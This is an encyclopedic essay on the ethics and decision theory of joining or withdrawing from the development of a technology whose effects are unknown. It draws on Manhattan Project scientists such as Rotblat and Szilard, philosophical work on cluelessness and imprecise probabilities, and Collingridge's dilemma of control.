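# Taking Part in or Withdrawing from a Technology Whose Effects Are Unknown

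## What is the choice between taking part and withdrawing?

People who could help to build a new technology often have to decide whether to do so before anyone can tell whether it will do more good than harm. Engineers face this choice when someone offers them a job, and investors, advisers, companies and governments face versions of it too. Taking part means contributing labour, money, expertise or approval to a technology's development, whether to advance it or to change its course. Withdrawing means declining to join or ceasing to contribute, silently or publicly, alone or with others. People at AI companies argue about this choice today. The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a useful older case because its outcome is known. Scientists who had joined it for much the same reason later made different choices from one another and left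 records of why.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who realised early in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that he tried to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not make such weapons, but worried that German physicists would have fewer scruples. He spent that summer undecided. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he said he asked his teacher, Ludwik Wertenstein, who told him that it was a matter for Rotblat's own conscience but that he himself would not do the work. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool. He reasoned that if Hitler could get a bomb, only the threat of retaliation in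 kind would deter him from using it.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, at the start of 1944. The size of the American effort made him doubt that Germany could match it. He recalled in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner in March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Rotblat still carried on for months because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Late in the year he learned that they had abandoned their project. He asked to leave, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

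The events were probably messier than this story suggests. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, the memoir that first made it public, warned readers that he had left out personal elements that were not unimportant. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated", though "no less noble". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports Brown's argument that the British in effect pushed Rotblat out. On this account, French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their old chief, a known Communist. The resulting row between Washington and London gave James Chadwick, head of the British team, an interest in removing anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Wellerstein dates the start of the French trouble to December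 1944, but Rotblat insisted in 1989 that Chadwick had told him about Germany in October and that he made up his mind then. If he remembered correctly, the row may have eased his departure but did not cause it. But he was recalling a conversation from 45 years earlier, and the date surprised the historian interviewing him.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and they stayed after that fear had gone. Most often, they told him they were curious and wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct before they argued about the bomb's use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. Rotblat thought these groups were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide. Byers reports in *Physicists and the decision to drop the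 bomb* (2002) that the physicist Richard Feynman later said he forgot, in the race against time, to think about why he had joined.

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat had worked, called a meeting early in 1945 to discuss why they were still making a bomb with the war in Europe practically won. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he remembered about twenty people coming, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, who had advised against the meeting and then dominated it. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it, because delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations and should know about such a weapon when they planned the peace. Work continued after that conference ended in June, though this reason for it had then lapsed too, and the first test took place on 16 July.

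Work had slowed at the project's Chicago laboratory, and scientists there tried to influence what the government would do with the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island instead. James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Within days, Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists advised the government against a demonstration. Their *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) said they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end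 the war.

Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project by drafting Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, then tried a petition. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Groves held the petition back until August. Neither Truman nor Stimson ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

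### Forms of participation and withdrawal

Rotblat, Wilson and Szilard all helped to build the bomb, but there are other ways of taking part. American taxpayers unknowingly funded it, and the president and the army used it. Oppenheimer and his three colleagues advised on its use. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also gave advice, less successfully, when he urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to consider sharing the technology with all nations. Franck and his colleagues wanted it regulated, perhaps by rationing uranium ore internationally.

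People in these roles have very different powers. Whoever funds a project can end it, while a physicist can usually withhold only one person's work, and an adviser who does no technical work may have more influence than either over how the technology is used. People in these roles also know different things. Groves told workers only what their jobs required, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History points out that many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb. It is hard to see how they could have chosen to help make one, at least in the sense that Rotblat did.

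Withdrawal varies as much as taking part does. Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to have anything to do with the project, according to Marnham in *Shadow of the Bomb*. Rotblat joined and then left without publicly explaining why, because security officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues his reason, according to an obituary essay in The New York Review of Books. He agreed to say that he was worried about his family in Europe. A person can also refuse one kind of task and keep the job or the profession, as Wilson did after the war when he turned down secret projects but continued as a physicist. Finally, people can stop together, as those at Wilson's meeting might have done but did not.

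Szilard's petition counts as participation, since he was still chief physicist in Chicago when he wrote it. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of objection from within "voice", and contrasted it with "exit", or leaving. A person can choose exit without voice. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, told Szilard that he would quit if the moral objections ever convinced him, but that he hardly thought he should start protesting.

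### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How much these people could foresee differed from one question to another, and decision theorists have separate words for the main cases. They speak of risk when someone can list the possible outcomes and knows the probability of each. A factory whose long records show that one valve in 10,000 fails every year is running a risk in this sense. (Engineers often use the word for a quantity instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes: the probability of a bad event multiplied by its effect.)

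Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but have no good basis for assigning them probabilities. In 1942, Allied physicists could predict fairly exactly what a German atomic bomb would do, but they had no past cases from which to estimate how likely Germany was to build one.

Ignorance means not knowing all the possible outcomes. When manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s, nobody estimated the chance of damage to the ozone layer because nobody had thought of it. Chemists did not describe how these chemicals could cause such damage until 1974.

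A new technology usually involves a mix of unknowns, and the mix changes over time. By the end of 1944 the uncertainty about Germany's bomb program had largely gone, but Bohr's recurring question about what a nuclear arms race would do to the world was still as open as ever. Waiting to learn more also has a drawback, because a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known. The sociologist David Collingridge described this as the dilemma of control.

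### Comparing the options

The standard method for choosing under risk is to compare expected values. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. A very simplified version of Rotblat's decision shows how this works. Let *p* be the probability that Germany gets a bomb, *H* the harm that an Allied bomb would then prevent, and *C* the harm that an Allied bomb would cause in any case, through its use or through an arms race. Let *q* be the amount by which one physicist's work raises the probability that the Allies have a bomb in time. The expected value of joining, compared with staying out, is then:

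*q* × (*pH* − *C*)

Suppose that *H* is 100 and *C* is 10. If *p* is 30%, the bracket is 30 − 10 = 20 and joining is better, but if *p* falls to 1%, the bracket is 1 − 10 = −9 and joining is worse. Joining stops being better when *p* falls to *C*/*H*, which is 10% here. The figures are only illustrative, but the structure fits Rotblat's account rather well. Chadwick's news lowered *p*, and Groves's remark gave Rotblat reason to think that *C* was larger than he had supposed. Colleagues who expected the bomb to shorten the war with Japan were in effect adding another benefit inside the bracket, so the news about Germany did not have to change their answer.

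The term *q* depends on what would have happened if the person had chosen otherwise. If someone else would have done the same work just as quickly, *q* is close to zero, and neither joining nor leaving changes much. Los Alamos tested its bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. Such counterfactuals can stay in dispute long after the event, even when the archives are open. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study, concluded in 1946 that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before November 1945 without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Byers notes that historians still argue about this.

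The choice that seems best on the evidence available can also differ from the one that turns out to be best in fact. One of the scientists who started the Allied work recalls in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* that the German project had for practical purposes folded by 1942, but the Allies did not know this. So the threat that led Rotblat to Los Alamos in 1944 no longer existed. If only deterring Germany could justify the work, he was wrong in fact to join. His decision was much easier to justify on the evidence he had, because the possible harm was so large that even a modest probability of it could outweigh the reasons against joining. Since nobody can act on facts they do not have, it seems fair to judge people mainly on the evidence available to them.

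One weakness of that standard is that somebody else may control the evidence. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that Groves tried to limit how far the news about Germany spread, to keep the scientists working. Rotblat heard the news because he was close to Chadwick. A colleague without such a friend could have stayed on in good faith. But that colleague could also have asked about Germany, and choosing well on the evidence presumably includes making some effort to get it.

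Expected-value calculations give a harm the same weight whoever causes it, but many moral philosophers distinguish doing harm, such as pushing a man into a river, from allowing it, such as walking past while he drowns. They hold that doing harm needs the stronger justification. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, reply that the man dies either way. If the distinction is sound, it seems to favour withdrawal, because a physicist who builds a bomb contributes to the deaths it causes, while one who refuses at worst fails to prevent some deaths.

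It is less clear that withdrawing helps when someone has already taken part. Rotblat's experiments in Liverpool had helped to show that a bomb was feasible, and leaving Los Alamos could not take that knowledge back. Helping to make a dangerous thing may also create a duty to help contain it. Szilard and Teller disagreed about this. In *Szilard petition, cover letter*, which went out with an early version of the petition, Szilard (1945) compared silence among the scientists with the silence of Germans under the Nazis. He rejected the excuse that protest would have been useless, and he pointed out that the Germans, unlike the scientists, would have risked their lives. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, a letter of the same date, Teller (1945) held that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" gave its makers no special say in its use. He thought that decision belonged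 to the people as a whole, once they knew the facts. Teller's principle is attractive, but in July 1945 the public did not know that the bomb existed, and he expected the secrecy to lift only when the military situation allowed. For the first use, at least, Szilard had the better argument, because only people already inside the project could object.

### Why the choice is a dilemma

Either choice can do serious harm. If Allied physicists had stayed out and German ones had succeeded, Hitler might have had the only atomic bomb. The Allied physicists joined, and their weapon destroyed two Japanese cities after Germany had surrendered. Some of them later objected or left, but this did not prevent the bombings. The army used the bomb without warning despite objections from Franck and Szilard, who stayed on, and the project continued after Rotblat left.

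Work on a technology continues while someone who is unsure waits for better evidence, whether or not that person is helping. Some of the scientists Rotblat described planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test on 16 July, which left them three weeks before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. Others planned to wait until peace returned, so they took no part in that debate. Holding back from the start would also have been risky, because good intelligence about the German project reached Rotblat only in late 1944. A physicist who had waited until then would have been five years late if the fear of a German bomb had proved right. Forty years later, Rotblat still could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

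## Can unknown consequences give a reason to join or to refuse?

The calculation for Rotblat's decision included the harms he could name but left out effects that nobody had thought of, which may be most of an act's effects over a long enough time. An engineer who is unsure about a new technology could take this as a reason to stay away from it or to be there when the surprises come. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone has no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better overall consequences. They disagree about how common it is and what people should do about it.

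### Lenman's argument

James Lenman started the current debate in 2000 with an argument against consequentialism. It begins with how easily people change who comes into existence. Which child a couple conceives depends on timing down to the second, so anyone who briefly delays one of the parents very probably causes a different child to exist. That child will do different things and have different descendants. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, gives the first premise as the claim that acts of this kind normally have "massive and inscrutable" effects.

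In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a German priest's report that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor at Passau cathedral, had as a boy rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences, and so did every trivial choice that led to Kühberger's birth.

Lenman's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The unforeseeable effects of most acts are far larger than the foreseeable ones, which are a drop in the ocean.
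2. If consequentialism is true, all of an act's effects help to determine whether it is right.
3. So if consequentialism is true, people have no idea which acts are right.
4. An adequate moral theory has to be able to guide people's choices.
5. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

Some philosophers have tried to deny the first premise. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart thought that an act's effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, answers that effects on who exists grow from one generation to the next. Others have suggested that the good and bad surprises cancel out. Greaves replies by treating them as a random walk. If each surprise is equally likely to raise or lower the total value by one unit, the total's expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of surprises, reaching about 80 units after 10,000 surprises.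 The value of a good deed worth one unit will then rarely decide whether the deed turns out for the best. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

It is easier to doubt that a moral theory must always be able to guide people. The philosopher Richard Chappell imagines a box that, if opened, will either cause or prevent a future holocaust, with no clue as to which. The box's owner cannot act on this information but should obviously still care what happens. *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Even if we could never know what the world is like, it would not follow that there is no world.

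These replies may save consequentialism as a theory, but they do not help the owner of the box. Other moral theorists face the difficulty too, since, as Greaves points out, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. Lenman advised attending to the visible consequences. On that view, the unknown effects of an invention give nobody a reason to build it or to refuse.

### When unknown effects cancel

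Expected value can solve part of the problem because it depends on what people have reason to believe, not on what will happen. Greaves applies it to what she calls simple cluelessness, where for every way an act could lead to some distant effect, there is an exactly matching way the alternative could lead to it. Helping an old lady across the road might produce a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and there is no reason to think either more likely.

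Let *V* be the value of the distant effect (a large negative number, for a dictator). Let *r* be the probability that helping would produce it and walking past would not. By symmetry, *r* is also the probability of the reverse. The effect then adds this much to the difference in expected value between the two acts:

*rV* − *rV* = 0

The same is true of every other effect of this kind, so only the foreseeable effects are left to compare, even though the unforeseen effects will be enormous.

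This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities should be treated as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejected the principle, as many philosophers do, because the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red is one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when they are red and nine other named colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails, but argues that some restricted version must hold, because otherwise doctors would have no reasonable starting point for interpreting a medical trial.

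Chappell thinks that the reply does not need the principle. If people know nothing about an act's distant effects, those effects count neither for it nor against it, which leaves only the reasons people can see. He adds that the strength of a reason to save a life depends on how much good saving it does, not on how small that good is compared with everything else the act may cause. Joanna Burch-Brown gave a statistical reply in 2014. She argued that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on them even though they do not know most of what any single act will cause.

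In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek (2024) thinks the usual statement of the problem wrongly assumes that there is a fact about everything that would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a man helps an old lady when he could have gone to the pub. Hájek finds it absurd to say that, if the man had gone, the next coin somebody tossed would have landed heads, and equally absurd to say that it would not have. The problem remains even if the laws of nature fix everything, because the man could have gone to the pub in countless slightly different ways. Arriving a millisecond later might change who exists in a century, and nobody can choose between milliseconds. Hájek calls this inability clumsiness. If he is right, there is no complete history of what would have followed if Rotblat had stayed at Los Alamos, so it makes no sense to regret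 not knowing it.

His remedy is to compare the probabilities of outcomes given each act. He illustrates this with a Galton board, on which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell shape at the bottom. Although nobody can predict the path of one ball, the pile will predictably move left if the balls start further left. In the same way, people can be almost certain that giving to Oxfam has a better spread of possible consequences than going on a killing spree.

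Together these replies deal fairly well with ordinary acts whose general tendencies people know. They help less with a new technology, because nobody has seen enough of its effects to know its tendencies. Records of earlier technologies exist, but people who disagree about a new one usually also disagree about which earlier ones it resembles.

### Conflicting reasons

Greaves thinks a harder problem, complex cluelessness, arises when there are some reasons to think the less foreseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

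Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Charity evaluators recommend it mostly because the nets prevent young children's deaths. Preventing those deaths also affects the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Even the direction of the effect is in doubt, because parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive. Mogensen reports that some studies find that this offsets the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset. No principle of indifference applies here, because the arguments about overpopulation and innovation are not symmetrical, so the fact that both are inconclusive does not justify giving each side a probability of one half.

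Helping to build a new technology has the same structure. The physicists at Wilson's meeting wanted to finish the bomb so that the founders of the United Nations would know about it, while Franck and his colleagues feared that a surprise attack would destroy trust between nations. Neither reason has an exact counterpart on the other side. For example, leaving the bomb unbuilt was not just as likely to show the world what such a bomb could do.

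The conflict can even arise within one person's work. An engineer who makes a product safer may also help it spread sooner, because customers and regulators trust it more. We can predict the direction of both effects, but we often have no good way to compare their sizes. Other effects of taking the job are of the simple kind. If the engineer moves to a new city, the move will change who meets whom there and which children they have, but the engineer can ignore these changes.

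Greaves notes that her three conditions also fit everyday decisions, such as which job to accept, which most people make without deep unease. She suggests that either people worry too much about cluelessness when they give to charity, or the conditions do not fully explain the worry. This is a fair warning against exaggerating the problem. But someone choosing between two ordinary jobs can usually decide based on pay, colleagues and location. For someone asking whether a technology should exist at all, the effects that are hardest to weigh matter most.

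*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply by Lok Lam Yim, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. The distinction does seem hard to maintain. An old lady who crosses the road safely may go on to vote, or to leave money to a charity, and thinking of each possibility supplies a specific reason where there was none before. But this matters little to someone deciding whether to help build a technology, because that choice is complex wherever the line is drawn.

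### Choosing with a range of probabilities

One response to complex cluelessness is to settle on a probability anyway and calculate as usual. Greaves allows that this may turn out to be correct. A small example shows why many people find it unsatisfying. Suppose that joining a project is worth +10 if the newcomer steers it well and −8 if not, measured against how things stand on the day of the offer. If *p* is the probability of steering well, the expected value of joining is:

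10*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 18*p* − 8

If withdrawing is worth 0, joining is better whenever *p* is above about 0.44. The expected value of joining is +0.1 at 0.45 and −0.08 at 0.44. The decision could therefore depend on a difference of 0.01 in *p*, and nobody could defend an estimate that precise.

An imprecise probability avoids this false precision by using a range. Suppose the evidence supports any value of *p* from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected value of joining then runs from −2.6 to +2.8, and the newcomer needs a new rule for choosing. (Not everyone accepts ranges. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, models the problem without them, partly because some people find the case for them hard to grasp.)

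A cautious person might choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If withdrawing is worth exactly 0, this person withdraws, because the expected value of joining could be as low as −2.6. But withdrawing could also do harm, for instance by leaving decisions to someone less careful, or do good by making others hesitate. Suppose its expected value runs from −3 to +1. The same rule now leads this person to join, since −2.6 is better than −3, even though nothing about joining has changed. This kind of caution favours withdrawal only if one assumes that withdrawing is harmless, or at least has a milder worst case than joining. People who say "we don't know what this will do, so I should stay out" are usually making that assumption without arguing for it.

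The worst-case rule has other faults. Mogensen objects that it forces people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, which may be rational but surely isn't rationally required. In some sequences of choices, it also requires people to pay to avoid free information.

Mogensen finds the maximality rule, which is more permissive, at least as plausible. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. If withdrawing is worth 0, the newcomer may either join or withdraw, because joining is better at the top of the range and worse at the bottom.

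If withdrawing is worth between −3 and +1, the answer depends on how its value varies with the value of joining. Suppose *p* mainly reflects how easy the technology is for anyone to steer. When *p* is high, whoever takes the newcomer's place will probably do fairly well too, so withdrawing is worth +1 when joining is worth +2.8, and −3 when joining is worth −2.6. If the values in between change steadily, joining is better at every probability, and the rule requires it even though the two ranges overlap. If withdrawing is instead worth most when joining is worth least, neither option is always better, and both are permissible. Anyone arguing that both are permissible must therefore consider whether the same unknown fact makes both choices go well or badly, as well as how uncertain their effects are.

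The maximality rule can go wrong over a series of choices. Mogensen describes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, with two bets on an event whose probability is very uncertain, say between 0.1 and 0.8. One bet pays $15 if the event does not happen and costs $10 if it does, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, but the rule permits turning down each one. Similarly, a person who keeps refusing to take part in new technologies might have an acceptable reason each time and still do worse overall than someone who accepted some of them.

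Greaves considers two further rules. Under the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option does better at any probability in the range. If joining is better at some probabilities and withdrawing at others, neither is permissible. Under the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible. Greaves tentatively prefers the supervaluational rule as an account of why such choices feel uncomfortable. If theory permitted both options, she argues, people could pick one at random, as a hungry donkey should between two equally good bales of hay. Hájek treats Greaves's problem as separate from Lenman's and thinks "indeterminacy" would be a better name for it than "cluelessness", because being clueless means not knowing an answer that exists, and here there may be none.

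Mogensen concludes from the maximality rule that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants treats to seriously ill children. The conclusion depends on how large the long-run stakes are. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Nobody knows whether the foundation's bednets raise or lower that risk by so small an amount, so nobody can show that they have the higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. Mogensen doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future avoid this problem, because nobody can observe whether they work.

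The same reasoning would leave almost everyone free to join or refuse almost any important technology, at least as far as the overall good is concerned. Mogensen is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right, but says he cannot find a decision theory that supports them and still takes the uncertainty seriously. His difficulty suggests that people should be wary of anyone who claims that the long-run consequences plainly favour joining or refusing.

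### Effects nobody has thought of

In the example of the newcomer, the possible outcomes could be listed. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people cannot conceive of many of the relevant futures, much as nobody conceived of damage to the ozone layer when chlorofluorocarbons were first used in refrigerators. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. It makes ordinary expected value hard even to define, because multiplying an outcome's value by its probability requires some idea of what the outcome is.

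DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, which shares the title *Cluelessness* with Greaves's article, gives the argument in three premises. The first is that to prefer one act to another on grounds of the impartial good, people must expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. The second is that if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they cannot say how that idealised self would compare the two acts. The third is that their understanding of any act's total consequences is that coarse. It follows from these premises that no act is preferable to any other on those grounds.

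A natural objection is that unforeseen effects should cancel, as they do in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that learning about one unexpected effect should change what people expect of the others, which breaks the symmetry. A chemist who learned in 1974 that one apparently harmless gas could damage the ozone layer had reason to look again at similar gases. One commenter replied that people should just adjust their estimates in the direction the new information points. DiGiovanni responds that it points in several directions at once.

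Another objection is that unawareness affects small decisions too, yet nobody is clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, and that cluelessness begins when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. An engineer deciding whether to help build a technology can often judge whether it will injure its first users, but judging whether it will make the next two centuries better probably depends on such choices.

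The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of the argument in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, declined to award the top prize of up to $50,000 and said that their minds had not changed significantly. Two of the three had written the arguments under discussion, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the critics failed.

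Elliott Thornley's winning essay showed that even a wide range of probabilities can rule some options out. The newcomer described earlier, for whom withdrawing is worth 0, might also be offered a part-time advisory role with half the effects of joining and a fixed loss of 0.5. The role's expected value runs from −1.8 to +0.9. The maximality rule permits it, because it beats joining at the bottom of the range and withdrawing at the top. But it is not the best of the three options at any probability, and tossing a coin to decide between joining fully and withdrawing has an expected value 0.5 higher than the role's at every probability. So the newcomer has at least one justified preference, for the coin toss over the advisory role, even though the role might have looked like a prudent compromise.

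Clifton found the argument neat but not very persuasive. An option can be the best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another. In Clifton's example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be the best choice under one reasonable set of probabilities, while leaving to push for a pause in AI development is better under another. Clifton thought such thin support should not override other moral views.

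Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For joining (−2.6 to +2.8) against withdrawing (−3 to +1), this gives 1.1 ÷ 4.7, or about 0.23, a mild preference for joining. If withdrawing is worth exactly 0, the figure drops to about 0.04. Degrees of preference seem closer to how people weigh such choices than a rule that gives no preference if even one probability in the range would reverse the ranking. But Clifton objected that the edges of these ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. This is a serious objection, because raising the best case for withdrawing from +1 to +3 shrinks the preference from 0.23 to about 0.02.

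### What people can still act on

Where unknown effects are symmetrical, foreseeable effects can settle the choice. In complex cases, setting the unclear effects aside requires a further argument. Chappell argues that people should keep their initial judgement until somebody shows them a better one. This is reasonable for bednets, whose foreseeable effect is to save children's lives. It is more doubtful for a new technology, because the effects people foresee most clearly are usually the ones its makers intend. Anyone who counted only those effects would tend to approve of whatever inventors proposed, and would have approved of chlorofluorocarbons, for example.

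People also have duties to particular people, which do not depend on adding up all the consequences. DiGiovanni accepts that norms such as honesty and compassion can guide people who cannot tell whether the total consequences of a choice are good or bad. An engineer who knows that a safety test failed should not sign a report saying that it passed, and can know this without forecasting the long-term effects. In another essay that shared second place in the competition, an anonymous author tried to rebuild concern for consequences on a similar basis, proposing, roughly, that people consider how a choice affects each individual and set aside those for whom they cannot tell. DiGiovanni liked the approach but doubted that it would guide action, because most choices seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

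Most philosophers who believe in duties to particular people think that a bad enough outcome can override them, and Hájek quotes John Rawls's remark that a moral doctrine that ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". So an engineer might still wonder whether some distant disaster justifies breaking a promise. It seems sensible to ask for a specific disaster and a believable way that keeping the promise would lead to it, since one can imagine some disaster following from keeping almost any promise.

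Although the range of probabilities does not settle whether to join, it can still settle whether to investigate first. Suppose the newcomer could find out in advance whether steering would succeed, and would join only if it would. With withdrawal worth 0, the expected value of this plan is 10*p*, which runs from 3 to 6. At every probability in the range, this is at least 3 higher than the better of joining and withdrawing without finding out. Under all the rules above, the newcomer should therefore find out first if doing so reduces the plan's expected value by less than 3.

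Real inquiries never give such complete answers, and inquiries into a technology's distant effects may reveal almost nothing until it is too late to use the answers. But much of what determines *p* is easier to find out. Before accepting a job, an engineer can ask who decides when to release a product and whether anyone's objection has ever delayed a release. Rotblat's decision to leave depended on a fact of this kind. People he knew had already learned that Germany had abandoned its project, so he could decide without first settling Bohr's question about a nuclear arms race.

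## Is there a duty to shape a technology while its effects are still unknown?

Even a careful engineer can't answer some questions about a new technology until people are using it, and by then it may be too late to change much. David Collingridge described this "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that by the time people know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, "control has become costly and slow". According to Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, Alexander Graham Bell designed the telephone for commercial use and could not imagine that anyone would use it privately. The car illustrates how hard it is to change a technology later, since whole cities had grown up around it before people understood what its exhaust did to them.

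Any duty to shape a technology therefore has to be one that people can carry out in partial ignorance.

### Making mistakes easier to correct

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage deeply with the rest of his argument. Collingridge assumed that people will make mistakes, so he advised preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light early and cost little to correct. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody can estimate this in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because people who have sunk less money into a mistake lose less by abandoning it.

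Suppose a country has to choose between one large power station of a new design and several small ones. The large station is worth +10 if the design works well and −20 if it does not. The small ones are less efficient, so they are worth only +7 if the design works. But the country can stop after building one of them, so failure costs only 3. If *p* is the probability that the design works, the expected values are:

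Large: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

Small: 7*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 3

The large station is better only if *p* is above 0.85. Someone who knows only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.8 should choose the small ones, because they do better at every value in that range. The figures are invented, but they show why people can follow Collingridge's advice even when they know little about the odds. They mainly need to know how much a mistake would cost to undo, which is often easier to judge than how likely the mistake is.

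Collingridge also looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct, such as long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. He studied nuclear power, the US space shuttle, prefabricated high-rise housing and large irrigation schemes. He noticed that forecasters can also trap a society in one technology, through what he called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build extra capacity to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the growth makes the forecast seem right.

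His advice has a gap, though, because correction can begin only when somebody notices the error. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed most of these tests, since a refrigerator is small, fairly cheap and easy to replace, but nobody found the mistake for about four decades. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals, and affordable substitutes probably helped. Even a technology that is easy to change needs people looking for signs of harm. Genus and Stirling raise a different concern, that small, reversible steps may be too slow for problems such as climate change.

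The dilemma is also milder in some fields than in others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well since the 1970s. These include risks from new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as through a known pollutant, and from systems such as civil aviation, whose designers build in several layers of protection. The same countries have found it much harder to deal with newly discovered causes of harm and with broad, loosely defined capabilities with many uses. The case for acting early is strongest for technologies with such broad capabilities, whose effects are also the hardest to foresee.

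### Who has to act

Collingridge showed when a technology is easiest to influence, but not whether anyone has a duty to influence it. Many scientists after the Second World War thought they had no such duty. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued that scientific freedom was essential and that society should not burden researchers with responsibility for what others did with their results.

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, rejects this view. She argues that everyone has a general duty to avoid recklessness and negligence. Someone who burns brush off a field in a dry summer is reckless if they know the fire may spread and light it anyway, and negligent if they should have considered that risk but didn't. Becoming a scientist does not cancel this duty, because people do not value knowledge above all else. For example, they would not hand over their children for chemical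 testing, even though scientists could learn a great deal from it.

Some jobs excuse people from general duties. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody in a laboratory has a corresponding job. Scientists make many choices that outsiders never see, and they are often the only ones who can tell what might go wrong. Before the first test of the atomic bomb, some physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all human life. Hardly anyone outside the secret project could have raised the question. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and concluded that such a reaction was impossible.

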